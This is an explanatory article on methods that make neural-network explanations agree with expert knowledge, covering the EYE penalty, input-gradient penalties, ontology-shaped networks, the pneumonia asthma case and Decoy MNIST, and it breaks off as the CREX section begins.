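# Making neural network explanations agree with prior knowledge: penalties for expert-known features and networks wired to ontologies

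## Why a model's reasons can be steered without changing its predictions

An explanation (or interpretation) of a model is a statement of which inputs or internal parts its predictions depend on, and how much. Experts sometimes reject the explanation of a model that predicts well because it relies on a feature they consider irrelevant or ignores one they know to matter. Two families of methods bring explanations into line with prior knowledge. One adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, so that the model relies more on the features experts trust. The other builds a neural network from an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts and their relations, so that each internal node is labelled with a known concept. Most ontology-built networks come from biology because molecular datasets usually have far more measurements per sample than samples, and outside knowledge narrows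 the range of models that training has to search (Thapa, Kinali and colleagues, 2025, *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*).

### Features, weights and named nodes

The data for such a model form a table. Each row is a case, for instance a patient, and each column is a feature, for instance age or the activity of one gene. A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. A neural network repeats that operation many times over. Each of its nodes computes

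a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are the node's inputs, the w's its weights, b a constant and σ a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values by zero. The nodes stand in layers, and those between the input and the output are the hidden nodes. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss, a measure of prediction error on known cases, as small as possible.

The weights of a small linear model explain its predictions. Researchers can't read a network with thousands of weights this way, so they compute attributions, which measure how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses input gradients as attributions. An input gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly.

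Hidden nodes ordinarily have no meaning that anybody chose, but an ontology can supply one. The overview of the Gene Ontology (GO), the standard catalogue of gene functions, gives the example of "hexose biosynthetic process", the making of six-carbon sugars such as glucose. This term has two parents, "hexose metabolic process" and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process", because biosynthesis is a kind of metabolism and a hexose is a kind of monosaccharide, or simple sugar. Planteome, a plant-biology resource that carries the same terms, lists more specific ones below it, including gluconeogenesis. Annotations tie genes to terms. In a network shaped after this fragment, the genes annotated to gluconeogenesis would feed a hidden node of that name, which would feed a node for hexose biosynthesis, which would feed both parents.

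The Gene Ontology Consortium (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, counts 39,906 terms; over three years its editors added 768 and removed 4,173. The Consortium's reviewed set of human annotations covers 84% of protein-coding genes. "Established knowledge" in this field is therefore an incomplete record from a particular date, and a method that enforces it also imposes its gaps on the model.

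### Two identical columns

Suppose the same blood test appears twice in a table, once from the laboratory's file (x₁) and once from the ward's (x₂), and the two columns agree in every row. A linear model predicts a patient's risk as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. If the best sum is 2, the weights (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all fit equally well. For a patient with a test value of 3, all four models predict 6, but their attributions (weight times value) are (6, 0), (0, 6), (3, 3) and (15, −9). A doctor who saw the last pair would conclude that a high reading in the ward's file lowers the risk.

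When different internal weights give the same outputs, the data cannot determine which weights are right. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a figure in which the pairs of weights with equal loss lie along a straight line of slope −1.

Training still has to pick a point on that line. Plain gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, changes both weights by the same amount at every step. The difference between them stays at its random starting value, so the explanation depends on how the weights were initialized. Standard penalties narrow the choice, but they don't use any knowledge about blood tests. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights,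 rules out opposite signs but leaves every other split tied. They also proved that any strictly convex penalty, such as the sum of squared weights, makes the two weights equal.

Now suppose the hospital plans to stop keeping the ward's file. A penalty on w₂ alone uses that knowledge by pushing w₂ to zero and w₁ up to 2, without changing any prediction on the recorded data. If x₂ is 0 for everyone once the file is gone, the model with weights (2, 0) still predicts 6 for the patient above, while the model with weights (0, 2) predicts 0. Steering is only sure to leave predictions unchanged on cases like those already recorded, and the reason to steer is usually to affect predictions on future cases.

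Real data rarely contains exact duplicates, but a dataset often admits many different models with about the same minimum error. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set formally as all models whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best one observed, and notes that the same prediction may have different explanations under two such models.

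In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models for images, medical scans, text and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did equally well on held-out data from the same source but diverged on stress tests of how they would behave in use. These results suggest that pushing a model towards the right structure need not lower its test performance.

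In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it follows the model's own attributions, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it decides every pair. When features are correlated, one good model can rank feature j above k and another k above j. A stable and complete ranking has to pick one order, so it is unfaithful to one of the two models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable attributions in 68%. They list three ways to avoid the conflict: uncorrelated features, a procedure that always produces the same model, and a training algorithm with built-in preferences among features. Expert knowledge can supply such preferences. Caraker and colleagues instead recommend averaging the attributions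 of many models and reporting a tie, which is more honest when the experts have no good grounds for choosing.

Networks can also favour one rule so consistently that retraining from different random starts never reveals an equally accurate alternative. Ross and colleagues built a toy set of five-by-five-pixel images that two rules classify equally well. One rule tests whether the four corner pixels share one colour, and the other tests whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. Their network learned the corner rule every time. When they penalised its sensitivity to the corners, it learned the other rule.

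### The asthma rule

In a well-known medical case, a model's reason was visible and wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in the United States that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard linear method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor.) A less accurate system produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

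The pattern was in the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would have put them in danger. This explanation of the pattern is the doctors' inference. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS abstract of Caruana's own retelling, reports their judgment that such patients "probably" received faster care. Ross and colleagues say the model predicted hospital readmission, but it predicted death.

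The project shelved the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. Its researchers could have repaired the asthma problem by dropping the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, among other ways, but they could not find out which other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable additive model, in which each feature or pair of features contributes a separate term, to 14,199 patients from the study. It scored higher than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843) and learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons. An expert can delete or redraw such a term. Retraining without the feature is less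 certain to remove the pattern, because correlated features may reproduce part of its effect.

When a blood test is duplicated in the data, a model can use whichever copy experts prefer without losing accuracy. The asthma case is different because the wrong reason helps predict outcomes in the data, so a model steered away from it by any method will probably score somewhat worse on patients from the same hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish ties, like the blood test, from structural conflicts, like asthma. A list of medically relevant features would not have prevented the error, because asthma belongs on any such list and the model was wrong about the direction of its effect.

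### Credible and faithful explanations

The rule-based system was interpretable, in the sense Ross and colleagues give the word: it explained its predictions in a form humans can understand. It lacked credibility. Wang and colleagues, who put the point as "interpretability does not imply credibility", call a model credible if its reasons agree at least in part with well-established knowledge and it predicts no worse than other models. They add that a model should follow the experts only where the data are consistent with them. The definition fits ties well. It fits the asthma case badly, because there the safer model must overrule the data. (D'Amour and colleagues use "credible" more broadly, for a predictor that people can trust in practice.)

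*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately represent the reasoning behind a model's prediction, from plausible ones, which only need to convince people. The asthma rule was faithful, although the reason it described was bad. Plausible explanations that aren't faithful are easy to produce, because a second program trained on explanations written by humans will write convincing sentences with no guaranteed connection to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. They also argue that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would need no explanation.

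A common test of an explanation is to erase the feature it ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. In the blood-test example, setting x₁ to zero changes the first model's prediction from 6 to 0 and does not affect the second model's, while setting x₂ to zero does the reverse. Both explanations pass, although they contradict each other, because they describe different models. Legitimate steering changes the model, and a faithful explanation changes with it. If only the explanation changes, its agreement with the experts is not evidence about the model.

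### Soft and hard constraints

The two families of methods correspond to two mathematical forms. Write L(W) for the loss of a model with weights W. The soft form is

minimise L(W) + λ·J(W),

where J is a penalty that grows as the model departs from expert knowledge, and λ sets its strength. Wang and colleagues' EYE penalty for linear models has this form. The hard form is

minimise L(W) subject to Wⱼᵢ = 0 for every forbidden link from i to j.

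The strength of a penalty matters when experts and data disagree, as an example with one weight shows. If the loss is (w − 1)², the data are fitted best at w = 1, but suppose the experts favour w = 0. With the penalty λw², the minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.1 for λ = 9, and never reaches zero. With the penalty λ|w|, the minimum is at 1 − λ/2 and reaches zero once λ is 2. The hard constraint sets w to zero regardless of the data, and the loss rises from 0 to 1. With the identical columns, any λ above zero is enough to bring w₂ to zero when the penalty falls on w₂ alone.

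Ross and colleagues chose the soft form because human annotations can be imprecise, and a feature deleted by mistake cannot be recovered. Builders of ontology-shaped networks have mostly chosen the hard form. As Thapa and colleagues describe it, the weight between a gene and a gene-set node is learnable if the gene belongs to the set and stays at 0 otherwise. A matrix of zeros and ones, called the link mask, records which links are allowed. *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration* (2026) calls networks with known biological structures built into them "biologically informed" or "visible".

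A designer chooses how strict to make the constraint and, independently, whether to apply it to input features or to the links inside the network.

| | On input features | On internal links |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | Reliance on disfavoured features costs extra (Wang and colleagues; Ross and colleagues) | The network may use links the ontology lacks, at a price (soft links) |
| **Hard** | The feature's effect is zero, as when Caruana and colleagues delete the asthma term | Only links in the ontology exist (ontology-shaped networks) |

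In the table, a constraint on features limits which inputs a model may use but doesn't name its hidden nodes. A constraint on links names the hidden nodes but still allows every annotated gene into the network, so the model could rely on a misleading pattern like the asthma rule, labelled as a recognised biological process.

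## A penalty that favours expert-known features in linear models

The expert yielded estimates (EYE) penalty of Wang and colleagues is a soft constraint on the input features of a linear model. Experts supply a mask r, with a 1 for each feature they know to matter for the outcome (a "listed" feature) and a 0 for every other feature (an "unlisted" one). A 0 means only that no expert has identified the feature as relevant, so it may still matter. The penalty is smaller for weight on listed features than on unlisted ones.

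### Two conditions for credibility

For linear models, Wang and colleagues turn their definition of credibility into two conditions. The structure condition applies to any group of correlated features that helps predict the outcome. Within the group, the listed features should share the weight, and the unlisted ones should mostly have zero weight. The performance condition is unchanged, and the comparison is with linear models trained under other penalties.

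Suppose a group contains four near-copies of one blood test, and experts have listed the first two as known risk factors. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) meet the structure condition, but (2, 0, 0, 0) don't, because a doctor reading the model would find a known risk factor missing. In a group with no listed features, only one feature should have a nonzero weight. Groups that don't help prediction are exempt, so a model need not use a listed feature that turns out to be irrelevant.

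Older penalties only partly meet the structure condition. The lasso sets some weights to zero but does not choose between identical columns, and a squared penalty (ridge regression) gives identical columns equal weights whether or not they are listed. A weighted lasso that penalises unlisted features twice as heavily drops the unlisted copies but does not choose between identical listed ones. In a linear model, the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues becomes a squared penalty on the disfavoured features, which shrinks their weights without making them zero.

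### The naive mixture

An obvious remedy is to put a squared penalty on the listed features, to spread weight among them, and an absolute penalty on the unlisted ones, to produce zeros. For one listed feature with weight k and one unlisted feature with weight u, this gives

q = (1 − β)·k² + 2β·|u|,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Wang and colleagues call this the naive penalty and show that it fails.

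In the earlier example of two identical columns, only one of them listed, the penalty alone decides how the total weight is split between k on the listed column and u on the unlisted one. Extra weight on the unlisted column always adds to the penalty at a rate of 2β per unit. For the listed column the rate is 2(1 − β)k, which rises with k. The rates are equal at k = β/(1 − β), and any weight beyond that goes to the unlisted column. With β = 0.5, this happens at k = 1. If the weights must sum to 1, the listed column therefore gets everything, but if they must sum to 3, it gets 1 and the unlisted column gets 2.

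Lowering λ weakens the penalty and lets the weights grow, so a developer who does this to fit the data more closely can reverse which of the two columns gets more weight. Wang and colleagues observed this reversal in a test with 100 generated cases and two identical columns. They measured the logarithm of the ratio of the listed weight to the unlisted weight, which is positive when the listed column has the larger weight. In Wang's dissertation, *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning* (2022), the log ratio for β = 0.6 is 1.83 at λ = 0.1 and −1.55 at λ = 0.005. Under EYE it is positive at all seven strengths tried, but only 0.11 at the weakest, where the penalty hardly affects training.

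Raising β postpones the switch (to k = 4 for β = 0.8) but leaves the listed features almost unpenalised. Wang and colleagues object that this overstates the features' relevance and harms accuracy when λ is large. Accuracy fell as low as 0.88 for β of 0.8 and above, against 0.96 to 0.98 for EYE at the same strengths. This is weak evidence of harm, because there were so few cases that EYE's own accuracy varied between 0.96 and 1.00.

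### From the mixture to EYE

The naive penalty fails because its two parts grow at different rates. Wang and colleagues fix this by keeping one curve of equal penalty and scaling it up and down.

Draw k on the horizontal axis and u on the vertical one. For two identical columns, the pairs of weights with equal loss again lie on a line of slope −1. A curve of equal naive cost meets the horizontal axis at a corner, where u is zero. That corner is the cheapest point on the line as long as the curve's slope there lies between −1 and 0. A slope of 0 would mean no penalty on the listed feature at all. Wang and colleagues chose −1, the value that wins the tie with the least bias towards the listed feature. The curve's slope is −(1 − β)k/β, so the corner has to lie at k = β/(1 − β). With β = 0.5, the curve through that corner is

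2|u| + k² = 1.

The EYE cost of any other pair of weights is the factor t by which one has to enlarge this curve to make it pass through the pair. Replacing u by u/t and k by k/t gives t² − 2|u|t − k² = 0, whose positive solution is t = |u| + √(u² + k²). For any number of features the formula becomes

EYE = U + √(U² + K²),

where U is the sum of the absolute weights of the unlisted features and K² is the sum of the squared weights of the listed ones.

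| Listed weight, unlisted weight | Naive cost (β = 0.5) | EYE cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.21 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 2.625 | 3.62 |
| 1, 2 | 2.5 | 4.24 |
| 0, 3 | 3 | 6 |

At both sums, the EYE penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the listed column, and tripling the weights triples the penalty. But the preference is mild near that point, where moving a tenth of the weight to the unlisted column raises the penalty only from 1 to about 1.006. If the columns differ slightly and the unlisted one fits the outcome a little better, the model will give it some weight. Wang and colleagues intended this result, which follows from the choice of slope.

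### Properties of the penalty

EYE is a norm, so it scales in proportion to the weights and is convex. With the usual loss functions, convexity means that training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one. Changing β only rescales the whole penalty, which λ already does, so only λ needs tuning. A developer who tries ten values of each setting needs 100 training runs for the naive penalty and ten for EYE.

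When no features are listed, K is zero and EYE is twice the lasso penalty. When every feature is listed, U is zero and EYE equals K, the square root of the ridge penalty, which gives essentially the same models as ridge regression at matching strengths. The mask r can also hold fractions. With r = 0.5 for every feature, the curves of equal penalty resemble those of the elastic net, Zou and Hastie's mixture of lasso and ridge.

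Listed features that duplicate each other share their weight. If two listed columns are identical, the weights (1, 0) cost 1 and the weights (0.5, 0.5) cost √0.5, or about 0.71. For features that are merely correlated, Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how far two listed weights of the same sign can differ:

|wᵢ − wⱼ| / Z ≤ √(2(1 − ρ))·‖y‖ / (nλ).

ρ is the correlation between the features, Z is the square-root term of the EYE formula, ‖y‖ is the length of the outcome vector and n is the number of cases. The bound is five times tighter at a correlation of 0.98 than at 0.5. The proof assumes squared-error loss and standardised features, but the experiments used logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes.

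When features are uncorrelated, EYE sets the weight of an unlisted feature to exactly zero if the data support it too weakly. It divides the weight of a listed feature by 1 + nλ/Z, which makes the weight smaller but never zero. Wang and colleagues write that credible models discard listed features that prove irrelevant, but under their formula, a feature that experts listed by mistake keeps a small weight.

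### Synthetic tests

The true weights are known in generated data, so Wang and colleagues could score how closely the learned weights within each group matched the pattern the mask calls for. They used a distance between distributions, where zero is a perfect match. In one test, they built ten groups of 30 features, half of them listed, with within-group correlations from 0 to 0.9. EYE matched the mask best at the higher correlations, while the lasso got worse as correlation rose. In another test, groups of ten identical features had between zero and ten listed members. EYE tied with the lasso and the weighted lasso in groups with no listed features and matched the mask most closely in all the others.

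Wang and colleagues also simulated mistaken experts. Each dataset had about ten groups of about 20 features, with a correlation of 0.95 within each group. They gave every group a random true weight, often close to zero, and put a random half of its features on the list of expert-known features regardless of that weight. Over 100 runs, EYE's total distance from the mask averaged 0.44, compared with 0.93 for the weighted lasso and 2.48 for the plain lasso. AUC was about 0.90 for every penalty. They conclude that EYE recovers from experts' mistakes.

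The simulation allows only one kind of expert mistake, which is listing features from a group that hardly matters. Because the procedure assigned the true weight in each group only to the listed features, the experts never named the wrong member of a group that does matter. That second mistake is more worrying because a proxy and the real cause are then nearly interchangeable in the training data. The AUC figures would not have shown it, since at a correlation of 0.95 almost any member of a group predicts about as well as another.

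### Predicting a hospital infection

The larger of the two clinical studies concerned *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that patients often catch in hospital. Wang and colleagues used 143,602 adult admissions to a large American teaching hospital, 1.09% of which led to a positive laboratory test. They excluded patients who went home or were diagnosed before the third day. Each day of a stay became one row with 4,739 yes-or-no variables, such as medication, procedures and location. With infectious-disease specialists, they marked 264 of these as risk factors known from the literature. They trained the models on the first five years of data and tested them on the most recent year. For each penalty, they chose the sparsest model that did not perform significantly worse than that penalty's best.

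The true weights are unknown here, so they used average precision (AP) to score agreement with the list. To compute it, they ranked the features by absolute weight, found the fraction of listed features among those ranked at or above each listed feature, and averaged these fractions. A ranking with all the listed features at the top scores 1.

The second study used public data on 4,000 intensive-care patients, a quarter of them held out for testing. The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of measurements. There were 130 features, and the expert-known ones were age and the 15 variables of an established severity score, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score.

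| Model | Infection: AP | Infection: AUC | Intensive care: AP | Intensive care: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| Weighted lasso | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| Weighted ridge | 0.031 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.810 |
| Lasso | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Elastic net | 0.031 | 0.754 | 0.153 | 0.818 |
| Ordered weighted lasso | 0.028 | 0.548 | 0.108 | 0.794 |
| Listed features only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
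| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

On the infection data, EYE's AUC was 0.015 lower than the most accurate rival's, but its explanation was much shorter. About 98% of its weights were close to zero (below a hundredth of the largest), which leaves roughly 95 features for a doctor to read, against about 680 for the lasso. At least 165 or so of the 264 known risk factors therefore ended up with almost no weight, even though EYE's AP of 0.204 was high compared with its rivals'.

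Wang and colleagues describe EYE's AP as an order of magnitude above the others, but it is about six times the best of them. A random ranking would score about 0.056, the share of listed features in the data, and a ranking with all 264 listed features at the very bottom would score about 0.028. The other methods scored close to that minimum, which is odd. The plain lasso and the elastic net did not use the list, so they should not have pushed its features to the bottom, and the weighted penalties favoured those features. The way the scoring ordered thousands of near-zero weights may explain part of the result. It is safer to compare EYE with a random ranking, and EYE scored between three and four times as high.

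The model restricted to listed features had an AUC of only 0.598, which Wang and colleagues take as proof that expert features alone are not enough. The listed features may be more predictive than this result suggests. Of the model's 4,739 weights, 99.8% were close to zero, so only about ten of the 264 listed features had any real influence. In the intensive-care study, where all 16 listed features carried weight, the gap was much smaller (0.754 against 0.815).

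Deleting competing features before training can also make a model agree with the list. Wang tested this on the intensive-care data by dropping every unlisted feature whose correlation with a listed one exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 gave an AP of 0.541 and an AUC of 0.760, while a threshold of 0.8 gave an AP of 0.260 and an AUC of 0.789. EYE scored higher on both measures at every threshold. Deletion depends only on how features correlate with each other, so if two unlisted features are equally correlated with a listed one but only one of them adds information about the outcome, it keeps both or drops both.

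### Scoring a model against its own list

AP measures agreement with the list used in training. A penalty that favours listed features should raise it, so a high AP shows that the penalty works as designed. It is not evidence that the list is right or that the model has found the causes of the outcome. The plain lasso and the elastic net are weak baselines on this measure because they did not use the list. The weighted lasso and weighted ridge did use it, which makes them fairer baselines, but Wang and colleagues penalised unlisted features at most three times as heavily as listed ones. A higher ratio would probably have brought more listed features to the top.

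The shuffled list is the most informative control. Wang and colleagues randomly permuted the mask, keeping the number of "known" features the same but making their selection arbitrary, and trained EYE again. On the infection data, AP was 0.031. They take this as a sign that bad advice does not badly bias EYE, and suggest that a low score could alert users to a conflict between experts and data. On the intensive-care data, however, the shuffled list scored 0.589, not far below the real list's 0.671.

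They suspect collinearity, meaning that the features are so correlated that many subsets predict about equally well. The way they built the features makes this likely. For each of 37 measurements, such as heart rate, they computed the maximum, mean and minimum over 48 hours. The listed variables were the most abnormal values of 15 measurements over the first 24 hours, and the most abnormal heart rate on the first day will often be the maximum or minimum over two days. Most listed features are therefore closely correlated with some unlisted ones, and a model can shift weight to whichever is penalised less.

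The paper doesn't state whether the AP of 0.589 refers to the shuffled list or the real one. The collinearity explanation makes sense only for the shuffled list. A model penalised to favour 16 arbitrary features could rank them highly because they were adequate substitutes for features correlated with them. If the score referred to the real list, a model steered towards arbitrary features would have ranked the real risk factors far higher than the lasso did (0.131), and nothing in the method would explain that. The infection score of 0.031 doesn't resolve the question, because penalties without any list scored the same.

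On that reading, EYE can make a model agree with almost any list when the features are strongly correlated. The proposed alarm, a drop in AP, would then fail to flag a bad list. AUC is a better measure of the value of expert knowledge. It was higher with the real list than with the shuffled one, by 0.023 on the intensive-care data and 0.005 on the infection data, but these differences apparently come from one shuffle each and have no error bars. Researchers later applied the same kind of control to networks by randomising the ontology.

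### When the list is incomplete

Wang and colleagues suggest that credible models may also hold up better when correlations change over time. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, put this to the test. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not in later use. They generated an outcome from two listed features, C₁ and C₂, and two relevant features that the experts had missed, U₁ and U₂:

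Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂.

They then added a shortcut S, which was tied to the other features in training but random in the test data. When S depended only on the listed features, EYE removed the model's reliance on it, as expected from the theory of identical columns.

EYE failed when S depended on the missing features. In one version S equalled −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, so the formula Y = 4C₁ + S fit the training data as well as the true one. On standardised columns, the EYE penalty is about 8.0 for the true weights, which use two unlisted features, and about 6.9 for the shortcut solution, which uses only one. The penalty therefore favours the wrong solution, and the model trained with EYE depended on the shortcut more than the model trained without any penalty.

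In a further series, Hong and colleagues raised the correlation between the shortcut and the missing features from about zero to 0.41. EYE's mean squared error on the test data rose from 0.20 to 5.89, while the error of an unpenalised model fell from 0.76 to 0.24. A lasso penalty on the unlisted features alone did better than EYE throughout, with an error of zero until the last step. Hong and colleagues attribute EYE's errors to the square-root term, which ties the listed and unlisted weights together, so the model can offset larger weights in one group with smaller weights in the other. Training error was practically zero in every case, so a developer would have had no warning. Because the data were free of noise and the shortcuts were artificial, the size of the effect is a poor guide to practice. But the same problem can arise whenever a relevant feature is missing from the list and a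 shortcut is correlated with it, and most medical lists are incomplete.

Even a complete list would not prevent a weight from having the wrong sign, as in the asthma rule. EYE ignores the sign of a weight, so listing asthma would reduce the penalty on the dangerous rule. Wang lists constraints on direction as future work.

Drawing up a list also takes experts' time, and Wang suggests mining the medical literature for candidates that experts then edit. Newer methods use a language model instead. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) describes one, LLM-Lasso, which uses a language model's judgement of each feature to set that feature's penalty in a weighted lasso. The method chooses how heavily to rely on those judgements by cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out portions of the data. Because that choice is noisy, the method can rely too much on them.

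## Penalties on the explanations of deep networks

EYE can single out a feature because a linear model gives each feature one weight. In a deep network, a feature's influence passes through many weights and differs from case to case, so the penalty has to act on attributions instead. Attributions change whenever the weights change, so training has to recompute them at every step.

### One training step

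A network with one hidden node can illustrate the procedure. Its output is f = v·σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ replaces negative values with zero. Let v = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, and suppose an expert considers x₂ irrelevant. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, training proceeds as follows.

1. Predict. The hidden node equals 2 and the output equals 4.
2. Compute the attributions. The input gradients are v·w₁ = 2 for x₁ and v·w₂ = 1 for x₂.
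3. Compare them with the expert mask. The mask covers only x₂, so the penalty is (v·w₂)² = 1.
4. Differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights. The derivative is 2v²w₂ = 4 for w₂, 2vw₂² = 1 for v and 0 for w₁.
5. Update the weights. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.05, the penalty moves w₂ from 0.5 to 0.3 and v from 2 to 1.95. The attribution of x₂ falls from 1 to about 0.59.

The same update includes the derivatives of the prediction error. The lower v weakens the effect of x₁ as well as that of x₂, and these derivatives can correct for this by raising w₁.

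Step 4 takes the derivative of a derivative, which ordinary training doesn't need. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, measured the added time and memory on a small image network. One pass through the training data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty and 11.2 seconds with a penalty on input gradients, while peak memory rose from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes.

Many other attributions take far longer to compute than input gradients. LIME, a popular method, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds per image for LIME and 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient. At LIME's rate, one pass through 60,000 training images would take more than a day.

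### The input-gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues train a network to minimise

prediction error + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ².

The mask entry Aₙᵢ is 1 if feature i is irrelevant for case n and the model should ignore it, and 0 otherwise. The EYE list instead marks the features the model should use. ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and the last term is an ordinary squared penalty on all the weights θ.

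The penalty only shrinks gradients. Increasing the gradients of relevant features would be harder to justify, because a network that is confident about a case should often have small gradients even for those features, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Ross and colleagues also decided against deleting the masked features, since the masks may contain mistakes. Another option was to vary the irrelevant features artificially during training, but that requires rules for making sensible changes in each new domain.

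In a linear model, f = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the input gradient of feature i is wᵢ for every case. A penalty on the squared gradients of f then becomes

λ₁ Σᵢ nᵢwᵢ²,

where nᵢ is the number of cases whose mask covers feature i. This is ridge regression applied to the masked features alone. The version with log probabilities differs slightly. In a two-class logistic model, it multiplies each case's term by (1 − 2p)², where p is the predicted probability, so confident predictions count most and a case at p = 0.5 adds nothing.

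Such a penalty shrinks weights without making them zero, and how far it shrinks them depends on the correlations between features. Take two standardised features with correlation ρ, and let b be the best weight for the second one without a penalty. If the mask covers only the second feature, the sum of the mean squared error and λw₂² is smallest at

w₂ = b(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + λ).

With λ = 1, the masked feature's weight is 0.5b when the features are uncorrelated and 0.16b when their correlation is 0.9. With λ = 10, it is 0.09b and 0.02b. The weight reaches zero only when the features are exact duplicates. The penalty therefore suppresses a misleading feature most when another feature can replace it and least when none can.

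### One list or a mask for every case

EYE uses one list for the whole dataset, while the matrix A can hold a different mask for each case. A single list makes sense for a table of patients, where a column always holds the same blood test. But the same pixel may show skin in one photograph and a sticking plaster in the next, and the tenth word differs from one review to another.

Ross and colleagues add that in a non-linear model a feature may matter only in particular cases, so a single list for all cases wrongly treats its importance as general. A linear model can't make use of masks that differ from case to case, because masking a feature in half of the cases only halves the penalty on its weight, as the formula with nᵢ shows.

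They used a single list for a test on tabular data. They joined 100 rows from a flower dataset (Iris) to 100 rows from a breast-cancer dataset, giving each row 34 features, four of them from the flowers. Both sets of features predicted the label. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test data but 81% when the flower features were missing. After training with the four flower columns masked, it did almost equally well with and without them.

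Masks for individual cases take more work. In the toy images where a network could use either the corners or the top row, Ross and colleagues had to mask the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make it switch to the top row. When every training batch included some masked images, 50 were enough.

### Decoy MNIST

The standard test of these methods is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They put a 4×4-pixel grey swatch in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the swatch's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 3 always came with shade 180. In the test images, the shades were random.

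Their network reached 96% test accuracy on the original digits. On the decoy version, its training accuracy was 99.6% but its test accuracy was only 55%. When they masked the swatches and penalised the gradients there, test accuracy returned to about 96%.

Other groups obtained the same recovery with other networks. Rieger and colleagues report a rise from 60.1% to 99.0%, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports one from 78.9% to 98.8%. The test is fairly easy, though, because the swatch never overlaps the digit and the masks cover the swatch exactly.

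Ross and colleagues recommend raising the penalty's strength, λ₁, until the penalty and the prediction error are about equal in size. Picking the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, as developers normally do, doesn't work here because held-out data from the same source contain the same swatches, so a network that uses them scores well. In Ross and colleagues' tests, making λ₁ ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the network did no better than guessing.

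They also devised a procedure for when no mask is available. They train a network, mark the features with the largest gradients for each example, and train a second network with a penalty on those gradients. Repeating this yields a series of models that rely on different features, and an expert can choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already recovered the original accuracy. Later networks sometimes relied on the swatches again, so the procedure still needs an expert who can tell which model uses the right features.

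### CREX and attribution by deletion

*Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduces CREX, a method for text that measures attributions by deleting words. Annotators highlight the words that justify a label, which are called a rationale. The mask r is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other.

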